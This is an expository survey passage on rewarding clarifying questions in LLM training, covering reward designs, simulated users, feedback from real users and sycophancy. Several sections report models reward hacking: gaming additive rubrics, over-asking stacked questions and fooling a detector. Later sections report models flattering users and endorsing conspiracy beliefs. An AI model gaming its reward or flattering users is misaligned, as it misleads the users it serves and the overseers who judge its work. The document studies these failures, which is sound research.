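Simulating later turns takes a lot of compute. An option that requires less is to keep the reply-level judge and instruct it to reward clarifying questions. The judge's input still ends at the reply, so its score can't reflect whether a question helped. The developer has to decide beforehand how much to reward a question and how much to penalize asking it.

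### A judge that scores only the question

*SpeakRL* takes this approach with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that learns to book hotels, trains and restaurants. In training, the model reads a conversation that contains an ambiguity and writes one reply, with its reasoning and its question in separately marked sections. The reward is

reward = format + question quality

The format score is 1 if both sections are present and in order, and a reply without a question gets partial credit at most. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gives the second score, which is 1 for a question that is relevant, clear and specific and moves the task forward, and 0 for a poor question or no question. A good question therefore gets a total of 2, a poor one gets 1, and a reply without a question gets less than 1, however good its answer is. This scoring has the opposite bias to the judge in the football example.

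In tests with a simulated user, the share of successful bookings rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8. The reward did not depend on whether a booking succeeded. So a reply-level judge can train a model to ask questions that improve later outcomes, at least when the judge can identify good questions.

The training data made this easier because every conversation in it needed a clarifying question, so a model could have learned to ask every time without losing any reward. The researchers acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalise unnecessary questions. The booking goals in the test also came from the same collection as those in training.

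They also trained a version with DPO on pairs of conversations that shared the same goal. In the chosen conversation, the assistant asked a question and completed the task, while in the rejected one it skipped the question and failed. This version succeeded 45.7% of the time, which is indistinguishable, given the variation between runs, from the 46.2% for the version rewarded directly for asking.

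### Credit only when the final answer is right

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, make the credit for a question depend on the outcome. Their model can interrupt its reasoning to question a simulated user, and it trains on versions of CollabLLM's mathematics, programming and document tasks. A wrong final answer earns 0. If the model asked at least one question and then answered correctly, it earns

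reward = 1 + H × (5 − n) / 4

Here n is the number of rounds of questions, up to five, and H is an LLM judge's rating of their helpfulness from 0 to 1. A correct answer without any questions gets a reward of 1. If the questions are fully helpful, a correct answer gets 2 after one round, 1.5 after three, and 1 after five.

Chen and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to answer clear requests directly. But the first question carries no penalty and earns a bonus whenever the judge finds it even slightly helpful. Suppose the model answers a clear request correctly 90% of the time and the judge rates a needless question at 0.3. Asking that question raises the expected reward from 0.9 to 1.17, which makes the cost of asking negative in the ask-or-guess rule.

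The trained model's behaviour fits this. On the short-story questions in Abg-CoQA, it asked a clarifying question on about 49% of the ambiguous items and 29% of the clear ones. Its error rates were almost the same as CollabLLM's. Because clear items are much more common in that test, more than four in five of its questions were probably unnecessary.

The researchers also removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed in mathematics. With the full reward, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 9.7% to 32.7%, and the model took an average of 1.8 turns to reach a solution. Rewarding only a correct final answer raised accuracy to 27.5%, which is about three quarters of the full gain, so most of the improvement didn't need a bonus for asking. When the bonus counted helpfulness but not the number of rounds, the average rose to 2.63 turns. When it counted only the number of rounds,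 the model committed too early and accuracy fell to 25.1%.

Another control model learned by self-play, without a simulated user to supply the missing information. It reached 20.8% in mathematics and 10.9% in programming, compared with 32.7% and 22.9% for the interactive version. On documents, the two differed by only 0.3 BLEU points, so talking to the user helped mainly where a missing fact could make the answer wrong.

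### Mixing complete and incomplete problems

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, first tested the effect of training a model with answer checkers alone. They trained two small Qwen models on mathematics problems and then gave them conversations in which the user states the facts gradually. The models tried to answer underspecified problems more often than they had before training. Wang and colleagues call this overconfidence, and the reward explains it, because the model earns nothing from a checker for asking a question.

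The same training still raised the larger model's accuracy in these conversations from 35.4% to 47.2%, because its improvement in mathematics outweighed the harm from answering too early.

ICPO adds problems that a language model has made unsolvable by removing one or two facts. A second language model classifies each reply to these problems. An attempted answer earns 0, while a clarifying question, a discussion of the problem, a hedge or a refusal earns 1. On complete problems, the ordinary checker still applies, so a needless question loses as much as a wrong answer, whereas SpeakRL's reward has no such penalty.

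| Training | 1.5B model, gradual facts | 7B model, gradual facts | 7B model, complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 35.4% | 27.7% |
| Answer checker | 26.1% | 47.2% | 37.8% |
| ICPO | 32.8% | 55.4% | 38.2% |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over the untrained models, but the gains over training with the checker alone are 26% and 17%.

Not all of this gain comes from rewarding questions. One alternative method, which only keeps training from narrowing the model's range of replies, reached 51.6% with the larger model, achieving over half of ICPO's gain over the checker. The test also can't distinguish asking from waiting. It uses the setup from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, where the simulated user reveals the next fact even if the model hasn't asked. A refusal therefore works about as well as a question, and ICPO rewards both equally,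 although a real user might leave after a refusal.

### Rubrics that credit asking

A rubric can specify which questions deserve credit. *When and What to Ask* (2026) starts with requests that have had details removed and lists what is missing from each. Before the last turn, the rewards are:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers already | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about at least one item | 0.8 |
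| Asks about every item | 1.0 |

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and another question −2. This reward penalizes both irrelevant questions and never answering. But a single message that asks about everything scores highest, which encourages long lists of questions.

OpenAI's HealthBench grades health conversations using rubrics written by physicians. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, reports that it has 48,562 criteria. One of its seven themes is context-seeking, which tests whether a model notices that key information is missing and asks for the most informative part of it. The criteria don't always require a question. According to *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), when an unknown fact determines whether a situation is an emergency, a reply can either ask about that fact or explain what to do in each case.

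In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2 out of 100 on HealthBench's hard subset and Claude Opus 5 scored 32.0, after an adjustment for length and with extended reasoning turned off. These overall scores also reflect accuracy, completeness and clarity, so they don't show how well a model asks clarifying questions.

Some newer models seem to be getting better at asking for context. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that its medical model, which was trained to conduct consultations, improved on its predecessor especially in context-seeking. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek needed context less often than older models did, and less often than physicians who wrote their own replies, but it doesn't give the rates. Small models may lag, since context awareness was one of the two weakest areas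 for both versions of *MedPsy* (2026). Scores from different papers aren't comparable, though. In *MeditronFO* (2026), changing the grader moved one model's results by 6 to 12 points.

Training on a rubric can make a model worse even when each criterion is sensible. Most rubrics add up points, so a model can miss the most important criterion and make up for it by meeting several minor ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from clinical advice in which a reply first mentions calling 911 after 2,165 characters. After training on such a rubric, the model's replies met more of its criteria but were less appropriate than the untrained model's by physicians' separate criteria. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the loss. An additive rubric for clarifying questions could likewise let a model skip the most important question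 and earn points for several minor ones.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by separating essential questions from useful ones. On its five-point scale, a model that misses an essential question, or asks it too late to inform the decision, gets no more than 2. A model that asks all the essential questions but prioritises them poorly gets 3. The rubric credits an adequate question even if the patient can't answer it, so it still scores the question rather than the benefit of asking it.

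A better judge wouldn't solve the whole problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat the original model when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost to it when the same kind of judges compared overall quality. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness and irrelevance. A rubric that credits questions but doesn't mention needless ones has the same flaw.

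### Stacked questions and menus of options

Models can learn to ask questions poorly even when nobody deliberately rewards asking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the clinical counselling study, used a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies. A counsellor's best reply is often a question, so this kind of reward model can give questions too much reward in counselling and too little elsewhere.

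The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps and tested it on MindEval, where an LLM judge rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6. The reward model's score rose throughout, while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. In one example, a client mentions having ice cream with their wife after her dental appointment. The trained model asks what she was like on their first date, then offers to talk about the client's family or something else instead.

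The remedy, Dynalize, looks for such habits during training:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for flaws among the replies that the reward model favoured.
2. It can add one new penalty at a time to a list, such as a penalty for asking two or more distinct questions in one reply.
3. A smaller model checks every new reply against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward model's score.
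4. A penalty leaves the list once none of the replies in a training step trigger it.

The list gained a penalty for stacked questions at step 37 and one for menus of options at step 97. With Dynalize, the final MindEval score was 3.80, and two other LLM judges also rated the resulting model higher. The model now asks the ice-cream client one question, whether they went somewhere special or it just happened. That question still offers two options, which is natural in a single reply. The researchers are concerned about a pattern that spreads to most replies regardless of context.

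The evidence on stacked questions is slightly weaker than it looks, because the instructions to the model that writes the penalties list them as a typical flaw. The instructions don't mention menus of options, so the finding about menus is more independent.

Both patterns persisted in multi-turn training. They also persisted after the researchers tried to fix the reward model by retraining it on about 15,000 extra pairs, in which the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the other triggered at least one. MindEval scores again rose and then fell, and Dynalize again found that the reward model favoured flaws such as stacked questions and menus of options.

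### Charging for questions

Instructing a model to ask questions and giving it a bonus for asking both tend to produce needless questions, as happened with the prompted Qwen model and with Li and colleagues' bonus. The usual correction is to penalize each question, but how the model asks depends on what the penalty counts.

Double-turn preferences resolve ties in favour of answering, which barely penalises questions. A penalty per turn encourages putting several questions in one message, because three questions are penalised no more than one. CollabLLM's penalty per token removes that incentive, but a short question then receives almost no penalty, even if the user needs ten minutes to look up the answer.

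Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, combine two kinds of charge in a benchmark called RegretBench. Each request has several possible meanings, and a simulated user has one of them in mind. The model can ask up to five times before it answers. Its score is

reward = success − λ × (tokens the model writes) − penalties

Success is 1 if the model identifies the intended meaning and 0 otherwise, and λ is the amount subtracted from the reward for each token. The penalties are for asking questions that don't help separate the possible meanings, asking questions after the meaning is already clear, and failing to answer by the limit.

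Regret compares this reward with that of a reference planner, which knows the possible meanings and the questions that separate them but not which meaning the user has in mind:

regret = planner's reward − model's reward

normalised regret = regret / (planner's reward − reward of the best immediate answer)

A normalised regret of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did only as well as answering immediately. Regret measures the loss relative to this benchmark's own planner, whose conversational strategy isn't perfect. The table shows some results on factual questions with a cooperative user.

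| Model | Success | Questioning turns | Token cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2Think V2 | 0.74 | 4.1 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

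K2Think V2 is the most extreme case of high success with a low reward. It identified the right meaning more often than DeepSeek, but its reward was far below zero. It asked about three times as often as GPT-4.1 but used forty times as many tokens, so its score mostly reflects how much it writes and only partly how often it asks.

Llama 4 Scout is a better example of over-asking. It succeeded as often as GPT-4.1 but spent nearly one more turn per conversation asking questions and incurred over six times the penalties. Its normalised regret of 0.97 means that, with these penalties, asking questions was barely better than answering immediately.

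The ranking depends on the size of the token costs and penalties. If they counted twice as much, DeepSeek would overtake Gemini, even though DeepSeek identified the right meaning 11 percentage points less often. A developer who trained on this reward would make the same choice between a model that is right more often and one that asks fewer questions.

### How people respond to questions

Ideally, the people who have to answer questions should set the penalty for asking them. The SpeakRL and ICPO experiments used only simulated users. Chen and colleagues had eight members of their research group compare models on mathematics problems with a missing fact, without knowing which model was which. Across about 500 comparisons in total, participants preferred the model trained to ask 52% of the time and the reasoning model it was built on 20% of the time. Against a standard model, the split was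 35% to 22%, with the rest ties.

Every problem in that study needed a question, so the study shows that people like necessary questions. It doesn't measure how many needless ones they will tolerate. The writing study with CollabLLM offers limited evidence on this, since the prompted model's needless questions took up participants' time.

Basing the penalty for asking on satisfaction alone could also make it too low. In *Is That Clear?*, people overlooked flaws after answering questions, which suggests that being asked can make them trust a reply more than it deserves, and that trust would raise their ratings.

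### Why one price doesn't fit every task

Suppose a right answer is worth V to the user, a wrong one does harm L, and a question costs them k, all in the same units. Asking is then better than guessing when

a(1 − p)(V + L) > k

As before, a is the model's accuracy once it knows the meaning, and p is the probability of the likeliest meaning. Most of the rewards in this section score a right answer as 1, whatever it is worth. On that scale, the correct penalty for asking is k/(V + L), which falls as the stakes rise.

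In the football example, V is 1, L is 0 and k is 0.1, which gave a threshold of about 89% certainty for guessing. If the request is about a medicine and a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to about 99%. A model trained with the football values would guess too often about medicines, while training with the medical values would make it ask football fans too many questions. Ta and colleagues also note that extra confirmation may be worthwhile in high-stakes uses.

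The burden k also varies. Someone with chest pain may lose valuable time answering questions, which is a good reason to give conditional advice first. Each question is also less useful when the user answers vaguely. When the simulated user in RegretBench gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash took nearly twice as many questioning turns, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. In product searches, where many items can match a request, none of the three models tested did noticeably better than recommending something immediately.

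Even two versions of one benchmark can use different prices. To adjust HealthBench scores for length, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* uses

adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)

with c = 0.0000784 for the hard subset and 0.0000294 for the professional version. A reply of 4,000 characters loses about 16 points out of 100 on the first and 6 on the second. A question of 200 characters gains about 14 and 5 points, simply for being short.

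A developer could vary the price of asking by task during training, but would have to know how much harm each mistake does. The developer could also let users set the price while the model is in use, as Horvitz's LookOut did. An agent that calculates the value of information can subtract a different price for each request. A model that learned a single price in training has no setting for adjusting it this way.

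## Simulated users and how well they stand in for people

To decide how much to penalize a clarifying question, developers have to estimate how much it helps, and most such estimates come from a language model playing the user. If that model answers questions more readily or more clearly than people do, training will reward asking too many or too few questions, even if the developer divides credit carefully among the replies.

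### What a simulated user gets and returns

A user simulator receives the conversation so far and a goal the assistant can't see. It returns the user's next message or a marker that ends the conversation. Suh and colleagues took the simulated users' goals from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, by having a model summarise what each person wanted. Their simplest simulator is an ordinary chat model told to role-play a human user and avoid giving too much detail.

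For factual questions, the simulator may also receive the correct answer, which helps it reply to unexpected clarifying questions but lets it reveal the answer. Developers therefore reject replies that contain the answer, as Zhang, Knox and Choi did, or have the simulated user deflect irrelevant questions, as Su and Healey did.

How useful a question is depends partly on when the simulated user reveals facts. If the user reveals a fact only when asked for it, the assistant can't succeed without asking. In Laban and colleagues' setup, the next fact arrives whatever the assistant does, so waiting works as well as asking.

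### How simulation distorts the value of a question

Simulated users nearly always answer clarifying questions, so testing with them overstates how valuable those questions are. Suppose a fifth of real people close the window when the model asks which sport they mean. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.62, not 0.80. If more than about 29% leave, guessing is better.

Simulated users also answer a tenth question as well as the first. But they keep going after mistakes too, which can make questions look less valuable than they are. Under the correction rule, a simulated user who fixes every wrong guess gives the model a reason to guess first, whereas real people may give up after a wrong answer.

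A simulated user with a written goal has settled preferences from the start. Simulation therefore overstates the value of questions about details, because a real person may not know which tokenizer they prefer until they see a draft. It also gives too little credit to questions that help people work out what they want, although one participant in the CollabLLM study liked the assistant for this kind of help.

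When the simulated user and the assistant are similar models, they write alike. The assistant gets complete, tidy answers that it can easily use, so asking seems more useful than it would be with people. But if the simulated user's first message is just as thorough, little is left to ask about, and asking seems less useful than it would be with people.

### The same agent with people and with simulators

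Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured several of these differences in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent, in this case GPT-5.2, handles airline and retail requests. They had 451 people play the customer in its 165 tasks, then replaced the people with 31 simulators.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators tended to give order numbers and other details before the agent asked, and they rarely pushed back when something went wrong. Simulation therefore probably made questions look less necessary on these tasks than they are.

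Telling a simulator how people behave is not enough to make it act like them. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

People also often disagreed with the automatic reward about whether a conversation had succeeded. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful, and they judged a third of its successes to be partial successes or failures. It isn't obvious which verdict is right. The benchmark can reject a valid solution, but customers can't see the shop's database, and in the RLHS study people were satisfied with bad advice until they learned the outcome.

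*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 18 retail tasks and participants from four countries. GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulated customer. The researchers ran every task five times in simulation and picked three tasks at each level of success, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With people in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%.

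The gap is larger for some groups of tasks. On the tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Selection explains part of this, since a task with a true success rate of 31% fails five times in a row about 16% of the time. It doesn't explain the fall from 60% in simulation to 39% with people on moderately difficult tasks, although each figure is based on only three tasks.

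The agent averaged 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English, almost the same as in simulation, but 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on the simulator would have overestimated the agent's average with the second group by about 11 points.

Participants in both studies had a script and were paid to finish, so they also knew what they wanted and had a reason to keep answering. Neither study can show how often real customers leave when an agent asks them a question.

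### Training with users who leave things out

An obvious remedy is to train with less helpful users. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this by giving each sentence in the simulated user's finished messages a fixed probability of being replaced with "[inaudible]". The simulated user's goal and behaviour stayed the same, and it received no sign that anything was missing.

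They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on two sets of customer-service tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| User in training | τ²-bench, complete replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

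Masking lowered success in every case, and training with masked replies didn't help. Mixing the two kinds of user or gradually increasing the masking made no reliable difference either.

Asking more often didn't help much, and the value of a question depended heavily on when the model asked it. On ToolWOZ, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the model ask five times as often after a masked message, but success changed by less than two points. The researchers then revisited 150 moments where masking seemed to have removed something the task needed. Restoring the lost text raised success by 11 points. Asking once, at that moment, for the text to be repeated recovered 41% of this gain, or 25% when they kept only the cases that passed a later check. Asking after every masked message recovered 12%.

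Bao and colleagues address this credit assignment problem with STAGPO. Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note of what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Training then compares turns from different conversations when their notes describe the same situation. With masked users on ToolWOZ, this raised the 4B model's success rate from 74.8% to 81.5%. For a smaller model, writing the notes without comparing the turns gave no benefit.

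The masked user is still easier for the agent than a real person in one important way, because "[inaudible]" shows that something is missing. When a person forgets to mention a deadline, the text gives no sign of it.

### Simulators trained on real conversations

Developers can train the simulator on real people's messages instead of damaging a role-playing model's messages. In Suh and colleagues' study, participants preferred the assistant trained with such a simulator, while training with a role-playing one brought no gain. Tests with other simulators partly predicted the lack of gain. The assistant trained with the role-playing user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user, 20 points above the untrained model, but its advantage fell to 12 points with the simulator trained on real messages.

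Using a stronger model to role-play the user didn't clearly produce a better assistant, but using a larger simulator trained on real messages did. On real users' requests, the assistant trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator beat the untrained assistant in 67.9% of comparisons, and the one trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator beat it in 75.0%.

Simulators trained this way often wander from their goal, though, and specialised simulators did poorly on Zhou and colleagues' scripted tasks. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulator, UserLM-2.0, to do both. They rewarded it separately for conveying every part of its goal and for fooling a detector trained to recognise simulated users. When the detector stayed fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps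 by writing fewer, longer messages, so they retrained the detector every 25 steps.

In the evaluation of UserLM-2.0, a conversation counted as valid if it ended properly, covered at least 80% of the goal and passed as human on at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 met this fairly lenient standard in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, but still failed in more than half.

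The training also teaches UserLM-2.0 to keep the conversation going. The researchers removed conversations with only one user message, and the reward penalises ending before the simulated user has given the assistant the whole goal. Both choices make sense for testing assistants on long tasks, but they exclude people who leave after the first reply, whose behaviour matters most for estimating the downside of asking a clarifying question.

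Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a simulator to be difficult as well as natural. It learned from real conversations in which people had recorded why they wrote each message and what they thought of each reply, so it writes a private thought before it responds. Further training rewarded 13 habits found in those conversations, such as changing the requirements, judging by unstated criteria and refusing to cooperate with clarifying questions, so an assistant can't count on getting its questions answered.

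The researchers then trained agents with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 as the user, keeping everything else the same, and tested them with nine simulators not used in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.54 against 26.10. A further method raised the average to 31.09. A coaching model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message and writes advice on the agent's reply. Training then raises the probability of the words that the agent would have been more likely to use with that advice. No people tested these agents, so the gain could still depend on something the simulators share.

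Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with human users and 82.4% to 84.4% with leading models as users. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with human users and a GPT-5.2 agent. If the human figure comes from that study, some of the gap reflects a better agent rather than an easier user.

Simulated users can sound like real people and still make the wrong decisions. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with 3,866 real customer-service conversations from a mobile app. A conversation counted as a success for the merchant if the customer left contact details. Real customers did so 51.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet playing the customer and 79.7% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. An assistant trained with Claude as the customer would learn that asking for contact details is nearly useless,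 while one trained with Doubao would learn to ask too freely.

TRACER, their own simulator, first learns to imitate real customers and then trains on whole conversations. Its rewards compare the simulated customer's level of interest with the real customer's, both during the conversation and at the end, and the simulated customer can drop out. TRACER's customers gave their contact details 50.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for a version trained only to imitate messages. Yet judges could tell that version from the real customer only 62% of the time, compared with over 98% for general models. Fluent imitation is therefore weak evidence that a simulated person will answer or leave at the right moment.

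A simulator used for training must also respond correctly to assistants it hasn't encountered before. When people played customers in 100 scenarios with seven assistants, the assistants' ranking by conversion rate almost matched the ranking TRACER produced (correlation 0.955). Chen and colleagues haven't yet used TRACER to train an assistant.

### Learning from real users' next messages

Developers can avoid simulation by learning from what people wrote after a reply. FACA uses a simulated customer's reaction in this way, but chat logs contain millions of real ones. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn them into credit for each word of the reply:

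credit = log P(word | conversation, user's next message) − log P(word | conversation)

The same model supplies both probabilities. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only one word. The model gives the extra words a lower probability when its context includes the objection, so training discourages them.

Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 selected conversations raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, from 49.3 to 51.9. Training on unselected conversations raised it to 50.7 and slightly lowered performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The method needs neither a reward model nor labels, but the gains are modest, and these tests don't measure how a conversation develops.

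The formula would also discourage clarifying questions that get a useful answer, though the researchers didn't test this. If the model asks "American football or soccer?" and the user says "soccer", the question becomes less likely when the model is shown that reply in advance, because the reply already answers it. Training would then make the model less likely to ask such questions.

Researchers disagree about how useful logged reactions are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using what users said in their reactions helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that LLM judges miss the benefit. When models revised replies from real conversations, seeing the user's complaint raised the share of problems fixed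 from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, an LLM judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

Another model judged whether errors had been fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. Agreement was high when the researchers had planted the errors, but even then the judge missed the large model's correct revision in 45% of cases. This supports using later turns, because the user had noticed something that a judge reading the replies did not.

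### When the user doesn't write back

Many people never send a second message. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop about 6,000 of the 20,000 selected conversations available to them because each contained a single prompt and reply. A person who leaves may have got what they needed or given up. A change of subject is nearly as hard to interpret, and the researchers' method treats it as neutral or mildly positive.

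Other systems treat the same behaviour differently. *TRACE* (2026), which looks for faults in AI agents, counts an abrupt end to a session as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat product that selected training examples partly by the predicted chance that the user would continue. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' messages, labels an unrelated new question "Cannot Judge".

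These choices can reverse the usual bias against questions. Suppose 100 people get a guess about football. It satisfies 54, who leave without a word. Of the other 46, half complain and half leave. Another 100 people get a clarifying question, which 80 answer and 20 ignore. If the developer counts an answer as a good sign and a complaint as a bad one, the logs show:

| Treatment of people who leave | Good signs for the guess | Good signs for the question |
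|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0 of 23 | 80 of 80 |
| Count them as dissatisfied | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Count them as satisfied | 77 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The question scores higher every time, and by far more than the true values of 0.62 and 0.54 justify. Rewarding any further message would be even worse, because the guess would earn credit only from the 23 people who complained. Users may stop writing after either a perfect answer or a useless one, so a developer needs evidence from outside the chat, such as a completed booking or a later rating, to tell the two apart.

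## Disagreeing with users, teaching them and manipulating them

A clarifying question delays the help a user asked for, but an objection or a teaching hint can replace that help altogether. The user may still dislike such a reply after seeing what it leads to, so developers who want to reward these replies have to decide whose judgment of the outcome to use and when to collect it.

Suppose a user asks a model to polish an angry email to their manager. The model can polish it, or it can first warn that sending it may backfire. Let h be the probability that sending it would be a mistake, s the chance that a warning changes the user's mind, L the harm this would avoid, and k the user's annoyance. Ignoring the risk of talking someone out of a good plan, the model should give the warning when

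h · s · L > k.

With h = 0.4, s = 0.5, L = 1 and k = 0.1, the warning reduces expected harm by 0.2 but causes 0.1 of annoyance. An immediate rating would mostly reflect the annoyance.

A clarifying question helps by giving the model information, but a warning helps only if it changes the user's mind. A model trained on the later outcome therefore benefits from being more persuasive, and it gets the same reward whether it persuades the user with good reasons or with pressure.

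### The preference for agreement

The best-known evidence that human feedback favours agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic preference dataset, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply annotators had chosen. The effect was small, since no feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful replies.

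The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored agreement, because each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections explained nothing. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, although agreement still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers also usually preferred explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, and people who held the belief themselves might have been less receptive to correction.

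Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether the user deserved agreement. An LLM judge placed replies on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what they said. The scale ranks a clarifying question as less agreeable than a neutral reply. The table compares the reply that annotators preferred with the alternative. The last column is the first figure minus the third, calculated only for invalid claims about morality or relationships.

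| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

When two replies differed, annotators chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference was about as mild as the one against replies with questions in UltraFeedback, and much of it was appropriate because the user was right. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is more worrying. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter, because visitors to Chatbot Arena may vote for the reply they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators from five countries were asked to judge replies in a study of differing values.

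LLM judges can add their own preference for agreement. The same researchers trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and compared it with models trained on rubrics that suppressed those values. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with suppressing them. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

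It is still uncertain how much of models' sycophancy comes from these preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of the evidence is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training algorithm.

### Which later outcome should count

The annotators in these datasets never learned what happened to a user who took the advice. The closest experiment is the RLHS shopping study, where people rated a misleading chatbot much lower once they knew the outcome. That study tested false product claims, though, not whether people come to appreciate being contradicted.

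Some later signals, such as whether users return, can also favour agreement. In a live experiment on personal conflicts, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated a sycophantic model's replies 0.38 points higher and their own likelihood of returning 0.51 points higher. They also became 1.06 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who treated returning users as evidence of good advice would reward the model that made people less willing to reconcile.

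Asking users again later works only if they discover the mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

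The researchers also found two groups of roughly 50 cases each in which the harm seemed to have happened. In one, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In the other, people had adopted conspiracy theories and similar beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held the belief. A follow-up rating would probably detect the first kind of harm but reward the second. These cases don't show how common either harm is, because the researchers saw regret only when the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it.

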